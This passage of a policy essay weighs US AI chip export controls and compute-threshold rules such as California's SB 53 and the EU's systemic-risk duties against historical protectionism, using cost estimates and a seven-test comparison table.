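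Restricting exports of AI chips may spur innovation in the countries that lose access to them. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro et al., 2025) reports that after China restricted exports of rare earths in 2010, industries elsewhere that depended on these metals invented and exported more. The controls on AI chips are too recent, and have changed too often, for a comparably clear result.

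### The machine makers' problem again

Britain's ban on exporting machinery hurt its machine makers for the supposed benefit of its textile manufacturers. American chip controls similarly divide companies that make equipment from companies that use it, and Nvidia is in the position of the machine makers. In 2025 it wrote off $4.5 billion after the government stopped sales of its H20 chip to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He was campaigning against the controls at the time, but the share clearly fell.

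Anthropic and OpenAI are in the position of the mill owners. They use chips, and the controls slow the Chinese labs that undercut their prices. Anthropic has asked for stricter controls for years, and in 2025 it wanted tighter limits on small purchases under the Diffusion Rule. The cloud companies have a similar interest. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Manchester's manufacturers had likewise worried that foreign orders would make machines more expensive at home. Congress dropped the bill, but the January 2026 conditions on the H200 gave American buyers much of what the bill would have given them.

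The controls matter far more to costs than the British ban did. By Gladstone's estimate, the ban raised foreign manufacturers' costs by half a percent at most. Suppose that compute makes up half of an AI developer's costs, and that a Chinese chip costs as much as an H100 but does 55 to 75 percent less work. The same computing would then cost 2.2 to 4 times as much, and the developer's total costs would rise by

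50% × (122% to 300%) = 61% to 150%

This is an upper estimate, since Chinese labs still have many Nvidia chips and Huawei may charge less. But even a tenth of it would be a much larger burden than British law put on any French mill.

The controls also shelter Chinese chipmakers in their home market, as Britain's ban on machinery exports sheltered machine makers in Belgium and Zurich. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion* (2025), first published in Dean Ball's newsletter, compares the Diffusion Rule to that ban. It argues that American machines sold at first because the better British ones were illegal or hard to buy, and that American makers then improved with practice. It also concedes that a great power may see no alternative to protecting a technology its position depends on.

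Beijing seems to want its chipmakers sheltered from foreign competition. After Washington allowed limited sales of the H200, Chinese officials discouraged their own labs from buying it, although it was better than any domestic chip they could get. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not pursuing the most powerful AI above all else. The policy would also make sense if the government had accepted the infant-industry argument and was willing to make Chinese labs use worse chips while domestic suppliers learned. Whether the plan could meet Mill's and Bastable's conditions depends on how fast Chinese chipmakers improve compared with Nvidia, which is also improving, just as foreign computer makers kept improving while Brazil protected its own.

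The limits on chips give Huawei customers, while the limits on chipmaking tools make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to fill their orders. This second effect favors Washington and has no parallel in Napoleon's blockade, which didn't stop French mills from getting spinning machines. Garcia Herrero notes that Chinese AI companies must also compete with phone and car chipmakers for the limited capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip factory. If the tool controls weakened while the chip controls stayed, the United States would be giving its rival the protection of an infant-industry policy.

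### The chip rules on the seven tests

| Rule | Harm | Availability | Even-handedness | Narrowness | Gain | Expiry | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chipmaking tools for China | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Limits on AI chips for China | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
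| Limit on Chinese use of data centers abroad | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Licenses for five more countries | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |

All five rules depend on the argument that compute helps the Chinese state build weapons, win wars or repress people. The argument is weak where it assumes that restricting companies' compute also restricts the army's. A government that controls its chip supply can give its military first claim on it, so a shortage falls mainly on shops, phones and chatbots. Supporters reply that a strong general-purpose model takes more compute than any weapons office could set aside, so the Chinese military would have to rely on commercial labs. The evidence that Chinese military bodies use DeepSeek's models supports their reply, at least for the most capable systems, but it gives little reason to worry about a Chinese retailer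 renting 800 chips to run a customer-service model.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China could soon be a $50 billion market. If Nvidia would have kept half of that as profit and could not have sold the chips elsewhere, export controls would have to prevent $25 billion of harm a year to justify its loss, before counting anyone else's. Cutting the yearly chance of a $2.5 trillion war by one percentage point would do that, but nobody can measure such a change. The case for the controls is strongest when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can then sell every chip to other customers and loses much less, so the controls need to prevent much less harm.

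The chip limits do fairly well by the legal standard of foreign availability, because Huawei's chips are not of comparable quality and there are not enough of them. The controls on chipmaking tools do best because so few companies make the tools, but they work only as long as the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperate. The MATCH Act would put pressure on such allies. The United States learned from its proposed ban on new uranium enrichers that this kind of pressure can go badly when partners think a rule serves American companies.

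The licenses for Malaysia and the other four countries show the clearest sign of protecting established firms. A Malaysian operator needs a license for the same chips that an American cloud company can install next door after promising monthly reports. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. If Chinese tenants leave, American cloud companies are well placed to take over the space. Officials can answer that American courts have power over companies based in the United States, which is a real difference. But a similar argument failed in the gasoline case because the United States had not seriously tried to arrange checks abroad. Offering the same exemption to any operator that accepts inspections and files the same reports would show whether security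 was the reason.

Some American investors would also be hurt. Garcia Herrero found that American private equity firms own four of Southeast Asia's ten largest data center operators and are considering selling them. Regional banks would suffer too, as they have made 31 percent of the $48 billion in syndicated loans to the region's data centers since 2023.

Tracking chips might be a milder way to prevent smuggling. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for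 comment. If Foster is right, the industry was using technical doubt much as pesticide makers use their knowledge of old products. Tracking would not show who was using a chip remotely, so it could more easily replace the licenses for the five countries than the limit on data centers.

None of the rules has an end date. The 18 months in the AI Overwatch Act are a minimum, and that minimum wouldn't require Congress to review the evidence afterward. A better trigger for a review would be the quality and quantity of Chinese chips, because a ban does little once China can make enough good ones. The protected American labs couldn't set off that trigger themselves.

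The November rule did badly on independence. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule also took effect two months before the deadline for public comments. Garcia Herrero expects its future to depend on talks before the trade truce with China ends on 10 January. If American officials give up the rule in return for rare earths, that would suggest they saw it partly as something to trade.

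### Duties that depend on training compute

California and Europe instead use computing power to decide which AI developers their rules cover. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue test. Lawmakers chose computing power because developers know how much they will use before training starts, while nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities until the model exists.

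With the same assumptions as before, an H100 completes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so the Californian threshold takes about 70 million hours of its time:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 70 million hours

At $2 an hour, a training run at California's threshold costs $140 million, while one at the European threshold costs $14 million. No small company would reach California's threshold by accident, and the revenue test spares most of those that reach it deliberately. In Europe, a well-funded start-up could cross the threshold with one training run. If compliance cost it $20 million a year, as in the invented example of the two developers, a year of compliance would cost more than the run.

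A fixed threshold also covers more companies each year as chips get cheaper and training runs grow, which was Ball's objection. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. They found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would instead cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Such a rule would exempt developers whose training runs are well below the largest, but regulators would need to know the size of that run, which developers often keep secret.

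The opposite error is more dangerous. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If an ability takes C₀ operations today, after *t* months it takes

C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and would drop below the European threshold of 10²⁵ after about 27 months. Estimates of the halving time range from 5 to 14 months, but the requirement falls at any rate in that range.

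Z.AI may already have provided an example. By its own account, GLM-5 used 40 billion parameters at a time and learned from 28.5 trillion tokens, which by the formula applied earlier to Kimi K3 comes to

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴

That is below the European threshold and far below California's. The later GLM-5.3, the model behind the cheap Firefox attacks, seems to come from the same family. Reinforcement learning may have pushed its total over the European threshold, but is unlikely to have pushed it over California's. Distillation makes the problem worse because the copier's total excludes the compute used to build the teacher model. New York's legislature recognized this in 2025, when it passed a bill that also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

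Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown partly defend compute thresholds in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better methods let small developers reach existing abilities, but they also let the largest developers reach new ones, so the largest usually encounter new dangers first. A threshold that covers them gives society some warning before those abilities spread. The warning is useful for dangers that defenders can prepare for in that time, such as software flaws. It is less useful in biology, where Amodei thinks a defense could take years.

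| Rule | Harm | Availability | Even-handedness | Narrowness | Gain | Expiry | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

These laws are much less useful than the chip controls for shielding firms from competition. They apply to their backers, including Anthropic, and take no customers away from rivals. The large developers already publish most of what California requires, so the law adds little to what they do. It may prevent little harm for the same reason, since each developer writes its own framework. Both laws get a "partly" for availability because dangerous models can come from developers below the threshold or abroad, where the laws don't reach.

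The expiry test matters more here for the threshold than for the duties. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold itself, and it can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if the model's abilities justify it. This flexibility helps the European rule keep up with the danger. It also lets officials single out a foreign developer, so they should publish the test results behind each decision.
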